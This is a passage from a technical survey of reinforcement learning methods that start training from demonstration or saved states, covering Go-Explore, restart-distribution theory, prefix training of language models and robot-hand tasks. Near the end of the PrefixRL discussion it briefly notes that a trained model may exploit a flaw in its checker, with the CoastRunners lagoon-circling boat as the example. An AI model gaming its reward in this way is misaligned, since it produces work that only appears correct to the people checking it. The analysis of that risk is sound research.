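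The second phase was unreliable with only one route to work from, succeeding in 40% of attempts in the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave each training run ten routes, each from a separate search, all five runs succeeded. However, a run needed to match only one of its ten routes from the original start. If each route had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one of the ten would work 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰), so this result is what one would expect even if training on the routes together had no added benefit. The result does show that searching has a practical advantage, because it makes spare demonstrations easy to produce.

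### Scores in Atari games

A person can also choose which features define a cell. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote simple code to read the character's position, the room, the level and the keys from the screen, and defined cells by those instead. For Pitfall, they used only the position and the room. The final network still received only the screen as input. In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues improved both versions and added a third that doesn't load saved games. The table gives the average scores of the trained networks in games with some randomness.

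| Version | Cells based on | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shrunken frames | 43,763 | Search found no reward |
| 2019 | Game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021 | Shrunken frames | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021 | Game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021, without saved games | Game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Best earlier algorithm in the 2021 comparison | – | 11,618 | 0 |
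| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |

In the 2021 version, game knowledge multiplied the Montezuma's Revenge score by about 40. In Pitfall, the 2019 search with shrunken frames visited 22 rooms but found none of the 32 treasures. The 2021 version, which keeps adjusting how coarse its cells are, found some.

The 2021 paper covers eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or that people still played better than algorithms. With shrunken frames alone, the trained networks beat the average human in all of them, including Gravitar and Pitfall, on which Salimans and Chen's method had failed. In Gravitar, though, the networks averaged 7,588 points, well below the 13,385 the search reached when the game had no randomness.

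Whether the searched routes were better than human ones depends on the version compared. With game knowledge, the 2019 networks scored about nine times as much as Salimans and Chen's agent. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to demonstration quality, particularly because their routes finished the third level and the human recording did not. With shrunken frames, the networks scored less than Salimans and Chen's 74,500, but they faced harder tests, in which the game sometimes repeated their previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

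### The robot and the shelves

In the 2021 robot task, a simulated arm must pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It gets a reward only when the object is on the right shelf. Researchers often restrict a robot's movements to make grasping easier to discover, but this arm can move its nine joints freely. PPO, the algorithm Salimans and Chen used, never received a reward in a billion frames of ordinary training in any of 20 runs.

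Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves within 20 million frames by loading saved states and moving at random. The second phase produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. A person had again chosen the features that defined a cell: the rough position of the gripper, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and the positions of the door and latch.

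To check whether this information was enough by itself, Ecoffet and colleagues gave PPO a bonus for visiting rare cells, using the same cell definition. These runs also found no reward in 2 billion frames. In all 20 runs that the researchers examined, the arm discovered how to touch and grasp the object. In 18 of them, however, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though grasping usually earned a larger bonus. This is fairly direct evidence of derailment, because the agent had found the state and had a reason to return, but rarely managed to.

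### Learning or search?

Go-Explore drew criticism for its use of saved games as soon as Uber announced it. In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI for games, objected that the method "throws the whole RL problem overboard and decides to simply search instead". He thought it might suit a warehouse whose layout never changes. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics company Kindred AI added that the real world doesn't behave identically every time and keeps changing while a robot computes its next move.

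Togelius's description fits the first phase, which searches without any training. Lehman and colleagues replied that many projects train in a simulator, and that only the finished policy has to cope with randomness. Their first tests had included very little randomness, only a wait of random length, up to 30 steps, at the start of the game. Critics asked for sticky actions, the random repeats that the later tests used. On Montezuma's Revenge, the networks trained with game knowledge had averaged 469,209 points in the first tests, but no more than 72,543 with sticky actions. After the group repeated the second phase, this time with sticky actions, the average rose to 281,264. Most of the original weakness therefore came from how the group had trained the networks, and the routes were usable.

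Some routes can't be repaired this way. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. Because the search saves its progress after every lucky step, it will eventually cross through the traffic. That route is shorter, so it replaces the bridge route. In the second phase the cars move differently each time, and no policy can follow the route reliably.

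The version without saved games avoids this problem. It trains a policy to travel to a chosen cell through the chain of cells that led there before, with a reward for each cell it reaches. Because the game contains random repeats throughout, a route through traffic would rarely work twice, so the policy would be much more likely to learn to use the bridge. Once the policy arrives at a cell, it explores either by acting at random or by aiming for further cells. Aiming for cells found about four times as many new cells as acting at random.

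This version easily beat earlier algorithms, so Go-Explore can work without resets. But after a similar number of frames on Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 97,728, while the version with saved games scored 1,731,645. The version without saved games also ended each episode at the first death, so the gap isn't purely an effect of resets. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the version without saved games only on the two games in the table, and always with game knowledge.

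### Language models as explorers

In a text adventure or a house full of objects, it is hard to define in advance what makes a state interesting. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) instead uses GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. GPT-4 picks the most promising state from the archive, chooses which actions to try from there, and decides which new states are worth keeping. The system returns to a state by loading it, as in the original method.

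In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations. A simple exhaustive search needs at most 1,152 operations, so this game is a mild test of exploration. The text adventures in TextWorld are harder. In one, Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method tested that found the coin in a large maze of rooms. It also solved 92% of games in which the player has to find ingredients and cook a meal.

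Lu and colleagues then replaced the model's decisions, one at a time, with simple rules. The table shows the success rates in the cooking game and in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance.

| Version | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| Model makes all three choices | 84% | 92% |
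| Random choice of restart state | 48% | 76% |
| Archive keeps every state | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 24% | 0% |
| All three replaced | 4% | 0% |

The model's choice of actions mattered most, more than its choice of where to restart. Go-Explore with visit counts and random actions also scored 4% and 0%, but it had only a few hundred steps instead of its usual millions.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) presents a successor to Intelligent Go-Explore and treats the instruction to choose a "promising" state as too vague. The model chooses a state by comparing each archived one with a global record of what the search has learned so far. It then makes several attempts from that state and updates a local record after each one.

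In these systems, the language model searches but its weights don't change. Other recent methods train the model by restarting it from partial solutions it has already written. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025), whose title echoes the Go-Explore paper, has the model write one complete solution. It then cuts the solution at the points where the model was least certain what to write next, and starts several new rollouts from each cut. It uses the rewards of those rollouts to estimate how good each partial solution was.

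*ExTra* (2026) restarts from points where the model was more certain, to make a rewarded continuation more likely. For each hard problem, it collects prefixes from all the model's attempts, scores them by average uncertainty, smooths the scores across prefixes with similar meanings, and continues from the prefix with the lowest score. However, a model can be confident and wrong, and a prefix from a failed attempt may already contain the mistake. The method also rewards novelty during training so that it has varied prefixes to choose from.

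A third method addresses the shortage of training data for late steps in a solution. Rollouts from the original prompt seldom reach any particular late step, so training has few examples that distinguish a good continuation of that step from a bad one. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) therefore samples repeatedly from selected late states. Like *ExTra*, it trains the model only on text generated after the restart, because several continuations of one prefix would otherwise reinforce the prefix several times.

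All three methods use only states the model reached itself. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), by contrast, a weaker model writes the prefix and the model in training completes it. The model in training therefore starts from partial solutions it would rarely have written. Human prefixes are used partly for the same reason, but here no person has judged whether the partial solutions lead to anything useful.

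### Human-reached and self-reached states compared

A human player picks out interesting states by visiting them, while a search relies on a rule, usually written by a person. In the 2021 search of Montezuma's Revenge that used game knowledge, the weights favoured cells where the character held the most keys. They also made a cell ten times less likely to be picked for each level it lay behind the furthest one reached. A human player would probably have the same priorities. Intelligent Go-Explore gets its priorities from a model trained on human writing. Some rules use only the agent's own experience. For example, *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an earlier method that ranks states by the error in the agent's estimate of their value.

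Recording a demonstration takes human time, while searching for one takes computation. Salimans and Chen needed only about 15 minutes of recorded play. In the 2019 experiments, the search with shrunken frames finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs, after an average of about 11 hours on one 22-core machine. With game knowledge, the search finished the first level in less than an hour and all three distinct levels in about seven hours. The second phase, which a human recording would also need, took longer than the search, at more than two days per run. Finding demonstrations was therefore the faster part of the work, provided there was a simulator that could save and load states. Reverse curriculum generation also needs such a simulator, but a person has to supply only one finished state.

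The methods also cover different regions. A recording follows a single path through the game, whereas Go-Explore's archive spreads over a wide area that includes dead ends. With game knowledge, Go-Explore reached all 255 rooms of Pitfall. However, the network doesn't practise across that whole area, because the second phase starts it only from points along a few routes, chosen by score rather than by a person. In the robot task these routes varied a good deal, and the robot threw the object onto the shelf in some and set it down gently in others. Reverse curriculum generation trains the policy across the whole area it finds, which should help a robot that gets knocked off course, but that area lies around the goal.

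A search can also miss places that a person reaches easily. Before Go-Explore, the only algorithms to score above zero in Pitfall in tests with any randomness had learned from human demonstrations.

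## When does changing the start leave the best policy unchanged?

When a trainer moves the start, J(π) averages over different states, so the policy with the highest average may no longer be the best one from the original start. In the simplest problems, the best policy stays the same and moving the start only saves time. Salimans and Chen explain how this saves time with a toy problem, the blind cliff walk.

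The agent has to walk along a cliff through a row of N states. In each state, one of its two actions takes it forward and the other sends it over the edge, which ends the attempt. The only reward comes at the far end. With N = 20, an agent that acts at random has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of making all 20 correct choices, so it needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward.

Working backwards, the agent starts with one choice left and needs two attempts on average to learn the right action. It then starts one state earlier, with one new choice to guess and one it already knows. Twenty stages take about 40 attempts. Each stage has on average one fall, which takes a single step, and one success, which takes as many steps as remain. The total is 20 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 230 steps. The sum in brackets grows with the square of N, while the number of random attempts doubles with every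 added state. Salimans and Chen found the same two patterns of growth when they ran a standard learning algorithm on the problem.

The estimate of 40 attempts depends on generous assumptions: the agent learns an action from one success, never slips afterwards, and faces an environment that behaves the same way every time. The estimate of a million depends on the pessimistic assumption that the agent learns nothing from a fall. An agent that recognised each state and remembered which action had been fatal there would fall at most 20 times, even from the original start. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) had already presented algorithms whose requirements grow polynomially, not exponentially, in general problems of this kind.

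Remembering falls only helps if the agent can recognize places it has been before. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study problems where each state looks different on almost every visit. The agent then can't tell where it is or when it went wrong, and it again needs exponentially many samples. Long written solutions are probably closer to this case, since a model seldom writes the same partial solution twice.

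### Restart distributions

In the cliff walk, the best policy is to take the safe action in every state, wherever the episode begins. More generally, in any problem with finitely many states and discounted rewards, at least one policy is best from every state at once. Kakade and Langford (2002) use this fact in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to justify training from a restart distribution μ, chosen by the trainer, instead of the original start distribution D. Such a policy maximises the expected return from both.

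A policy that is best from the training starts may not be best from the original start. If every episode of Montezuma's Revenge began in front of the key, a policy that made the jump to the key perfectly would maximise the training objective even if it walked off the first ledge from the original start. To prevent this, the training starts have to include the original start or lead the agent through the states that matter when it begins there. Kakade and Langford also warn that a restricted set of policies, such as those a small network can represent, may contain no policy that is best everywhere. The best available policy for the training starts μ may then do badly from the original starts D.

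They wanted a restart distribution because ordinary training gives almost no weight to states the agent seldom reaches. In one of their examples, the agent moves along a line of 50 states, where two of its three actions lead away from the goal. An agent acting at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then, its gradient estimate is zero, so it has no information about how to improve.

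Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a better policy and mixes a little of it into the current one. It stops when it can find no change worth making, and the number of rounds this takes doesn't depend on μ. The quality of the final policy does:

J_D(π*) − J_D(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² · maxₛ [ d*(s) / μ(s) ].

The symbols mean the following:

- J_D(π) is the expected return from the original start under the final policy π, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it on the scale of a single reward. J_D(π*) is the same for a best policy π*.
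- γ is the discount factor.
- ε is an upper limit on the average advantage still available, meaning how much better the best actions are than π's own, averaged over the states π visits from the training starts.
- d*(s) is the share of its time that π* spends in state s after beginning at the original start, with later steps counting less.
- μ(s) is the probability that a training episode begins in s.

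The last factor is the largest ratio over all states. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls this the distribution mismatch coefficient. In the cliff walk with γ = 0.95, the best policy spends at most a twentieth of its discounted time in any of the 20 states. If training starts are spread evenly over those states, the ratio never exceeds 1 (ignoring the state after the episode ends, where the agent has nothing to decide). If they are spread evenly over a million states that include these 20, the ratio reaches 50,000. With rewards of at most 1, the bound then rules out nothing unless ε is below one in 20 million.

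If the best policy passes through a state where no training episode begins, the ratio at that state has a zero denominator and the coefficient is infinite. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) states that the coefficient is finite only if training episodes can start in every state that has nonzero probability under the target distribution. When the coefficient is infinite, the bound puts no limit on the loss, but training may still succeed.

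ε can be tiny while the policy remains far from the best, because ε is an average that gives no weight to states the agent never visits. Suppose a demonstration follows a long corridor, but the best route is through a side door that the agent never visits. Going on from that door might be worth a great deal, but this has no effect on ε. Kakade and Langford also give a tighter form of the bound, which replaces μ(s) with the share of time that the agent itself spends in each state. If the agent goes through the side door often enough during training, the guarantee becomes useful again.

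They suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of where a best policy tends to go. A recording of a competent person is one source of such knowledge. They also propose keeping some weight on the original start D, using μ̃ = (1 − β)μ + βD, so that training may directly improve performance from D.

### One policy for each step

Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, gave working backwards a guarantee of its own. For a task of T steps, their algorithm needs a distribution μₜ for every step t, which describes roughly where a good policy would be by then. It starts with the last step and picks the rule that does best on average from states drawn from the last distribution. It then picks a rule for the step before, with the later rule fixed, and continues to the beginning. If each choice comes within ε of the best available, the result satisfies

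V(π) ≥ V(π_ref) − Tε − T·d(μ, μ_ref),

where V is the value from the original start, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, π_ref is any policy built from the allowed rules, and μ_ref describes the states it visits. The distance d adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions at each step and averages them over the T steps.

This guarantee is sensitive to different errors in the training starts than Kakade and Langford's. Suppose a good policy follows a single path of 20 steps, and 2.5% of the training starts at every step lie off that path. The distance is then 0.05 and the penalty is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is the whole range of the value. The mismatch coefficient would hardly change, because missing states raise it much more than extra ones do.

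Salimans and Chen describe their method as a form of dynamic programming and cite this line of work. But Bagnell and colleagues keep a separate rule for each step, so choosing the rule for an earlier step can't damage the rule for a later one. A single network trained backwards may forget what it learned about the end of the task while it practises the beginning.

The starting states can come from sources other than a person or the best policy. Bagnell and colleagues trained a new policy for a simulated two-legged robot, starting from states that a simpler policy had visited. The new policy's combined penalty per step for falling, moving at the wrong speed and using effort was 31% lower than the simpler policy's.

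### Later results on resets

The older results don't cover agents that must choose their own reset states, or networks that can't represent the policies the proofs need. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies an agent that can return to any state it has already seen, as Go-Explore does. It shows that the agent can learn efficiently if two conditions hold. First, a single distribution, which the agent needn't know, must cover reasonably well the states that all policies visit. Second, the set of value functions the agent considers must contain the correct one. Without resets, the best existing guarantees required considerably stronger assumptions about that set.

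Resets help because the agent can load one state many times, try an action, and average over what happens next. In ordinary training it may see that state only once, so it can't tell luck from a good choice. Mhammedi and colleagues present two algorithms that use resets. The first needs few episodes but an impractical amount of computation, and the second is more practical but needs stronger assumptions. They also describe a circular problem in choosing where to return, because an agent has to explore to find out which states are informative but has trouble exploring efficiently until it knows. A human recording avoids this problem by supplying the states in advance.

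Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a good list of starts isn't always enough. They constructed problems in which the mismatch coefficient is only 6 for every policy in the allowed set, but finding a nearly best member of that set still takes a number of episodes exponential in the length of the task. No policy in the set is best everywhere. This doesn't contradict Kakade and Langford, who assume the learner has a procedure for finding nearly the best improvement at each round.

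The construction adds decoy states that the agent can never reach from the original start. They behave like the good states except that the final reward is reversed. A quarter of resets lead to a good state, a quarter to a decoy and half to a bad state, where the reward is a coin toss. The correct sequence of actions wins from the good states and loses from the decoys, so it succeeds half the time overall. Every other fixed sequence also succeeds half the time, so practising from resets teaches the agent nothing.

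A recording that begins at the original start contains no unreachable states, so it can't produce this trap. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the algorithm of Bagnell and colleagues can still need exponentially many episodes, even when the allowed policies include a best policy and could have produced the starts themselves. To rule this out, the allowed set must satisfy a condition called policy completeness, which means that for every policy in the set, the set also contains one that takes the best action in every state, assuming the first policy chooses all later actions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) devotes most of a chapter to whether this condition can be relaxed.

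The difficulty goes away in problems with a modest number of underlying states if the agent can reset both to a well-chosen distribution and to any state it has seen. The distribution must also meet a stricter coverage condition. A game emulator with a recording can offer both kinds of reset.

### Backplay's theorem

Resnick and colleagues prove a result about speed, for an agent moving through a network of connected points towards a goal, with a penalty of 1 for each move. They ask how long it takes before information about the goal reaches the agent's estimate of the starting point's value. Let M be the greatest distance from the goal, α the chance that a move brings the agent one step closer, and m the number of steps by which the start moves back each time. The number of samples grows at these rates:

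- with Backplay, at most in proportion to (M²/m)·α⁻ᵐ
- from the original start, at least in proportion to M·α^(−M/2).

With M = 20, α = 1/3 and m = 1, the expressions come to 1,200 and about 1.2 million. Moving back four steps at a time raises the first to 8,100. These numbers leave out unknown constants, so they show how the number of samples needed grows, not how many a real agent would need.

The proof makes two assumptions that Resnick and colleagues call relatively strong. The first is that all points at the same distance from the goal have the same value, meaning that the agent takes equally long, on average, to reach the goal from each of them, even if one lies beside a side passage where it tends to get lost. The second is that the agent's progress depends, to a good approximation, only on its current distance from the goal. Few mazes satisfy either assumption. The exponential rate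 also can't hold for every α, since it requires random moves to lead away from the goal more often than towards it. On a line where both directions are equally likely, an agent reaches the goal after about M² moves, and starting it elsewhere saves far fewer moves.

The theorem is about how quickly the agent can evaluate a fixed policy, so it doesn't show that Backplay finds the best policy. It also doesn't cover tasks that start in many different places. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a binary tree, in which every point branches into two, and an agent that starts at a random tip and has to reach the root. One demonstration traces one path from a tip to the root. Half of the tips are on the other side of the root, so an agent starting there meets that path only at the root, where the episode ends. From another quarter of the tips, the agent joins the path one step before the root.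 They conclude that the demonstration gives no saving on average.

The mismatch coefficient leads to the same conclusion. When episodes start from random tips, the best policy visits every point of the tree, but the recorded starts cover only one path, so the ratio of the policy's visits to the recorded starts is infinite almost everywhere. Robots that handle objects in new positions and language models given a different problem each time have a similar mismatch unless the demonstrations are spread as widely as the task's starting states.

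### Prefixes from correct solutions

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model on original problems and on prefixed versions of them, using one supplied solution for each problem. The solutions come from models, but the first theorem below doesn't depend on that. I write the objective as M(π) = P(π) + J(π), where P(π) is the expected number of prefixed problems solved and J(π) is the expected number of original problems solved.

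 Their training set has 1,000 original problems and three prefixed versions of each.

The first theorem is that every policy that maximises M also maximises J, under two conditions. Every solution that supplies a prefix must be correct, and some best policy ν in the allowed set must produce all those solutions with certainty. The proof is short when put in terms of the training set:

1. No policy can solve more than all 3,000 prefixed problems, so M(π) ≤ 3,000 + J(π).
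2. The policy ν solves every prefixed and every original problem, so M(ν) = 4,000.
3. Any policy that maximises M must therefore also score 4,000. At most 3,000 of that can come from prefixed problems, so it must solve all 1,000 original ones.

The third step works only if the mix includes the original problems. The second condition is strong, because the network must be able to represent a policy that solves every training problem every time. A large network may well be able to do this for 1,000 problems, by memorising them if necessary.

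The second theorem limits how far the trained policy falls short:

J* − J(π̄) ≤ O( √(KL(ν‖π₀) / T) + √(log(T|F|/δ) / N) ).

Here J is the average success rate on the original problems, J* is the best achievable, and π̄ is an equal mixture of the policies from T rounds of training. N is the number of completions per round, F is the set of value functions the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. KL(ν‖π₀) measures how unlikely the supplied solutions are under the starting model π₀.

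If the starting model found each solution itself within R attempts, this last quantity grows only with log R, which is about 14 for a million attempts. Human solutions have no such limit. For a text the model would write once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, the quantity is about 230, and making the first term as small as in the million-attempt case takes about 17 times as many rounds. The theorem also covers a somewhat different algorithm, which fits a value function and draws prefixes of every length, while the experiments used a simpler update and three fixed prefixes per problem.

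The third result is a worst case in which prefixes help greatly. The model has to produce a hidden string of H bits and gets a reward only if every bit is right. With 40 bits and a million attempts from the original start, the chance of seeing any reward is about one in a million. With prefixes of the correct string, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with H. This problem is close to the cliff walk, except that a wrong bit doesn't end the attempt, so the model can't tell where it went wrong from where the attempt ended. However, the comparison is with learners that don't have the string, and a model trained simply to copy it would also solve the problem.

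### Breaking the conditions

The first condition applies to the complete solution, so a solution that contains a mistake and later corrects it still qualifies. If the prefix is cut after the mistake but before the correction, the model has to find the mistake itself. If a prefix comes from a solution that was never corrected, the theorem no longer applies, but the harm may be small. A model with enough room left in its output can discard the faulty lines and start again. If recovery is impossible, as for a robot that has cracked the egg, every policy scores zero from that start, which wastes training time but doesn't change which policy is best. The main danger is that a network may be too limited to treat sound and faulty prefixes differently, so learning to distrust faulty prefixes may make it worse at handling sound ones.

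If the reward is 1 for any correct answer, a clumsy solution causes no problem because it earns as much as an elegant one. If the reward falls with each step, as in Backplay's mazes, a roundabout path isn't optimal and the second condition fails. The best policy is still the same if the network can represent the best action in every state and the original start is included in training, but the bounds no longer guarantee that training will find it. The route the agent settles on first then depends on how it learns.

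Changing the start can change the best policy when a network has limited capacity. In a game with two rooms, for example, a person demonstrates the best route by taking the left door and then the right one, for 1 point. Taking the left door twice earns 0.6 points, and taking the right door in the first room ends the game with nothing. A tiny network that can't tell the rooms apart has to treat both the same way, so no policy available to it can reliably reproduce the demonstration. From the original start, its best policy is always to go left, for 0.6. If three in four episodes begin in the second room instead, always going left still averages 0.6, but always going right averages 0.75, and no random mixture of the two does better. Training would then favour always going right, which scores zero from the original start.

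The first theorem applies to policies that maximise the objective, and most training runs end before reaching one. A policy that solved all 3,000 prefixed problems and none of the original ones would score 3,000 out of 4,000. One that solved half of each kind would be far better at the task but score only 2,000. The first step of the proof shows that J(π) ≥ M(π) − 3,000, so a score of 3,900 guarantees at least 900 solved original problems, while a score of 3,000 guarantees none. A reverse curriculum that stops before it reaches the original start has a similar weakness, because the agent has never practised the beginning.

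These results hold even if the reward is wrong. In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, a solution is correct if the checker gives it a 1, even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning or exploits a flaw in the checker. The theorem preserves the optimum of the reward as written. If circling the lagoon is the highest-scoring way to play CoastRunners, it remains so when training starts from a human racer's positions, wherever the boat can still get back to the lagoon in time for the detour to raise the score.

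## How are robots trained from demonstration states?

To insert a plug into a socket, a robot hand has to reach the plug, grip it firmly, turn it the right way up, carry it to the socket and push it in. Random finger movements rarely get past the first step. Success is easy to define, though. *DemoStart* (Bauza, Chen et al., 2024) gives a reward of 1 when a simulated plug is within 2 mm of its final position and 0 otherwise. A simulator can load any saved state, so training can begin with the plug already above the socket.

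Other ways to train such a hand take a lot of human work. Bauza and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried two for comparison. They designed six extra rewards by trial and error, including one for reaching towards the plug with straight fingers. They also had six people operate the real hand with a sensor glove. The six people made 2,753 attempts to insert the plug, which took 27 hours spread over 36 days because the glove becomes uncomfortable after an hour. By contrast, recording 20 demonstrations in simulation took half an hour.

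### Backflips and block towers

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy motion-capture recordings of people. The character earns a reward at every step for matching the recording, mostly for having its joints at the right angles. A character that always starts at the beginning of the recording has trouble learning a backflip. Until it can land, jumping earns less reward than staying on its feet, so it doesn't jump and never practises landing. Peng and colleagues therefore started each training episode at a random moment in the recording, which could be in mid-air. They call this reference state initialization.

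To measure the effect of random starts, they tested the trained characters from a fixed starting pose. Out of a maximum of 1, the backflip scored 0.79 with random starts in training and 0.73 without them. The sideflip scored 0.82 with them and 0.72 without, while a spinning kick and walking did not improve. The backflip scores understate the difference, because the character trained without random starts never turned over in the air. It made a small hop backwards while staying upright, which matched enough of the recording to earn most of the reward. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

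DeepMimic's reward arrives at every step, so these results don't show whether random starts help when rewards are sparse. Nair and colleagues tested this by training their block-stacking arm with and without resets to random demonstration states. When an episode began from a recording, its goal was that recording's final arrangement. They used a sparse reward, given only when every block was in place, and a step reward, based on the number of blocks in place. The table shows the success rates.

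| Blocks in the tower | Reward | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sparse | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | Sparse | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | Sparse | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Step | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Step | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Step | 4% | 32% |

Resets helped most where the arm almost always failed without them, and they lowered success on the easier towers. With the step reward, an arm tends to stop partway because adding another block might knock over the ones already in place. Starting some attempts with a taller tower lets it regularly experience the higher reward. Nair and colleagues suspect that, where the arm doesn't get stuck like this, resets do harm by shifting practice towards late states and inflating the arm's estimates of those states' value.

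The evidence on tall towers is limited because each method had two training runs for four and five blocks and one for six. Every version in the table also used the behaviour-cloning term, without which the arm never stacked four blocks. The table therefore shows what resets add to imitation, but not what they could do alone.

### A separate schedule for each demonstration

An untrained policy that starts from a random moment in a long recording is usually too far from success to reach it. The backward algorithm avoids this by starting at the end, but Salimans and Chen used it with a single recording. A robot needs several recordings because objects lie in different places each time and people take different routes.

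*Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* (Tao, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) gives each recording its own reset point. For each episode, the method, RFCL, picks a recording, favouring those whose reset point has moved back least, and starts at or shortly after that point. The reset point moves back by four or eight steps, depending on the task, after three successes in a row from exactly that point. An episode that starts with n recorded steps left is limited to 1 + n/3 steps, so the policy has 21 steps to finish what took the demonstrator 60.

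Once the policy succeeds from the first state of every recording, RFCL widens the range of starting states. It draws 1,000 of the task's original starting states and adds the recordings' first states to them. It gives the most weight to states from which the policy sometimes succeeds, less to those from which it always fails, and the least to those it has mastered. At first, the starting states that the policy can handle tend to lie near the recorded ones, and this region gradually grows.

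Tao and colleagues tested RFCL on 21 simulated tasks with sparse rewards, usually with five demonstrations each. People recorded the demonstrations for only three tasks, all involving a robot hand. Scripts produced the demonstrations for 15 others, and a motion planner produced those for the remaining three. RFCL was the only method in the comparison to have some success on every task. On one of the hardest, inserting a peg into a hole in the side of a block, 29 of 30 runs exceeded 80% success within six million steps.

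Success can depend heavily on which demonstrations are used. Tao and colleagues trained five more policies with the same five demonstrations used in a failed run on the peg task. Three of these policies still had almost no success after two million steps. With another set of five demonstrations, all five policies learned the task.

RFCL also uses the demonstrations as training data, so its success doesn't come from resets alone. The closest thing to an ablation without resets is RLPD, a competing method that uses demonstration data in the same way but always starts from the task's original starting states. RLPD failed completely on the peg task and needed 20 times as many demonstrations as RFCL to learn to pick up a cube. On two easier tasks with the robot hand, it did slightly better than RFCL.

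The schedule also affected how quickly policies learned. Tao and colleagues counted the steps until a policy could succeed from the first states of all five demonstrations. This took an average of 241,000 steps with a separate reset point for each demonstration and 415,000 with one shared reset point. With random starts, as in Nair and colleagues' method, the policy still couldn't do this after a million steps. Removing the short time limits while keeping separate reset points raised the number from 241,000 to 335,000.

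### Choosing starts by trial and error

DemoStart has no reset points to move. Each copy of the simulator repeats three steps:

1. It makes a list of nine starts. The first is an original start, and the other eight are states from one randomly chosen demonstration, in the order in which the person reached them.
2. It tries the policy four times from the first start on the list. If all four attempts fail, it goes on to the next start, which is usually easier. If all four succeed, or the list runs out, it makes a new list.
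3. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it runs 50 episodes from that start and trains the policy on them.

A start with an even chance of success passes this test 88% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁴), while one with a 1% or 99% chance passes only 4%. Because the list begins with the hardest starts, training moves towards the original starts as the policy improves. This order also limits the harm from bad moments in the recordings, such as an unstable grip on the plug. A policy that keeps starting from such a grip may learn to recover from it instead of learning to grip the plug well.

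The method needed between 2 and 60 demonstrations per task. They could be clumsy or incomplete, since the policy never copies their actions. In 12 of the 20 plug recordings, the plug was already upright. The other eight only showed somebody turning it upright, so no recording covered the whole task. Two recordings of somebody handling a cube were enough for a task in which the hand turns the cube to show a chosen side.

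In simulation, the policies succeeded in at least 98.6% of tests on all five tasks. They were also much quicker than the demonstrators. Putting a screwdriver into a cup took the policy a median of 3.5 seconds, compared with 93.2 seconds in the recordings. Bauza and colleagues also took the method apart on the plug task:

| Training starts | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Original starts only | 0% |
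| 80% random demonstration states, 20% original starts | 0% |
| The same mixture, keeping starts with at least one success | 0% |
| The same mixture, keeping only starts with mixed results | 97.2% |
| Full method, trying the hardest starts first | 99.6% |

The policy learned the task only when the system started episodes from demonstration states and removed both the starts that were too hard and those from which the policy always succeeded. Using demonstration states alone failed, and so did removing only the starts that were too hard, even though both versions trained for twice as many updates as the full method. Keeping the easy starts probably hurt because, once the policy can push in a plug that is almost in the socket, such episodes take up much of its training.

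The test discards most of the simulated episodes, and it can count a start as useful when the outcome varies only by luck. In one recording, somebody drops the cube from a height, and from such a state the outcome may vary whatever the policy does. Good starts weren't enough to teach the policy to screw a nut onto a bolt. It learned to turn a nut that was already on the bolt, but not to pick one up. Bauza and colleagues solved this by changing half of the training cases so that holding the nut anywhere above the bolt earned the reward.

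### Demonstrations from demonstrations

*DiscoDemo* uses a reverse curriculum to generate training data. The curriculum has 20 reset points, one for each human demonstration, and is used to train a policy that has access to the simulator's exact state. This policy produces 3,000 successful attempts at each of four tasks: putting a banana into a bowl, stacking one cube on another, and inserting each of two differently shaped pegs. A second policy, which receives only camera images and the robot's own joint positions, learns from these attempts by imitation.

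Averaged over the four tasks, the second policy succeeded in 62% of simulated tests and 78% of tests on a real robot arm, compared with 40% and 39% when trained on the best competing source of data. Training on the 20 human demonstrations alone gave poor results. One competitor used the same resets and left out only a reward for finding varied solutions, and it also did worse. The gain over that competitor therefore comes from the reward, so this comparison doesn't show how much the resets contribute.

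### Generated contact states

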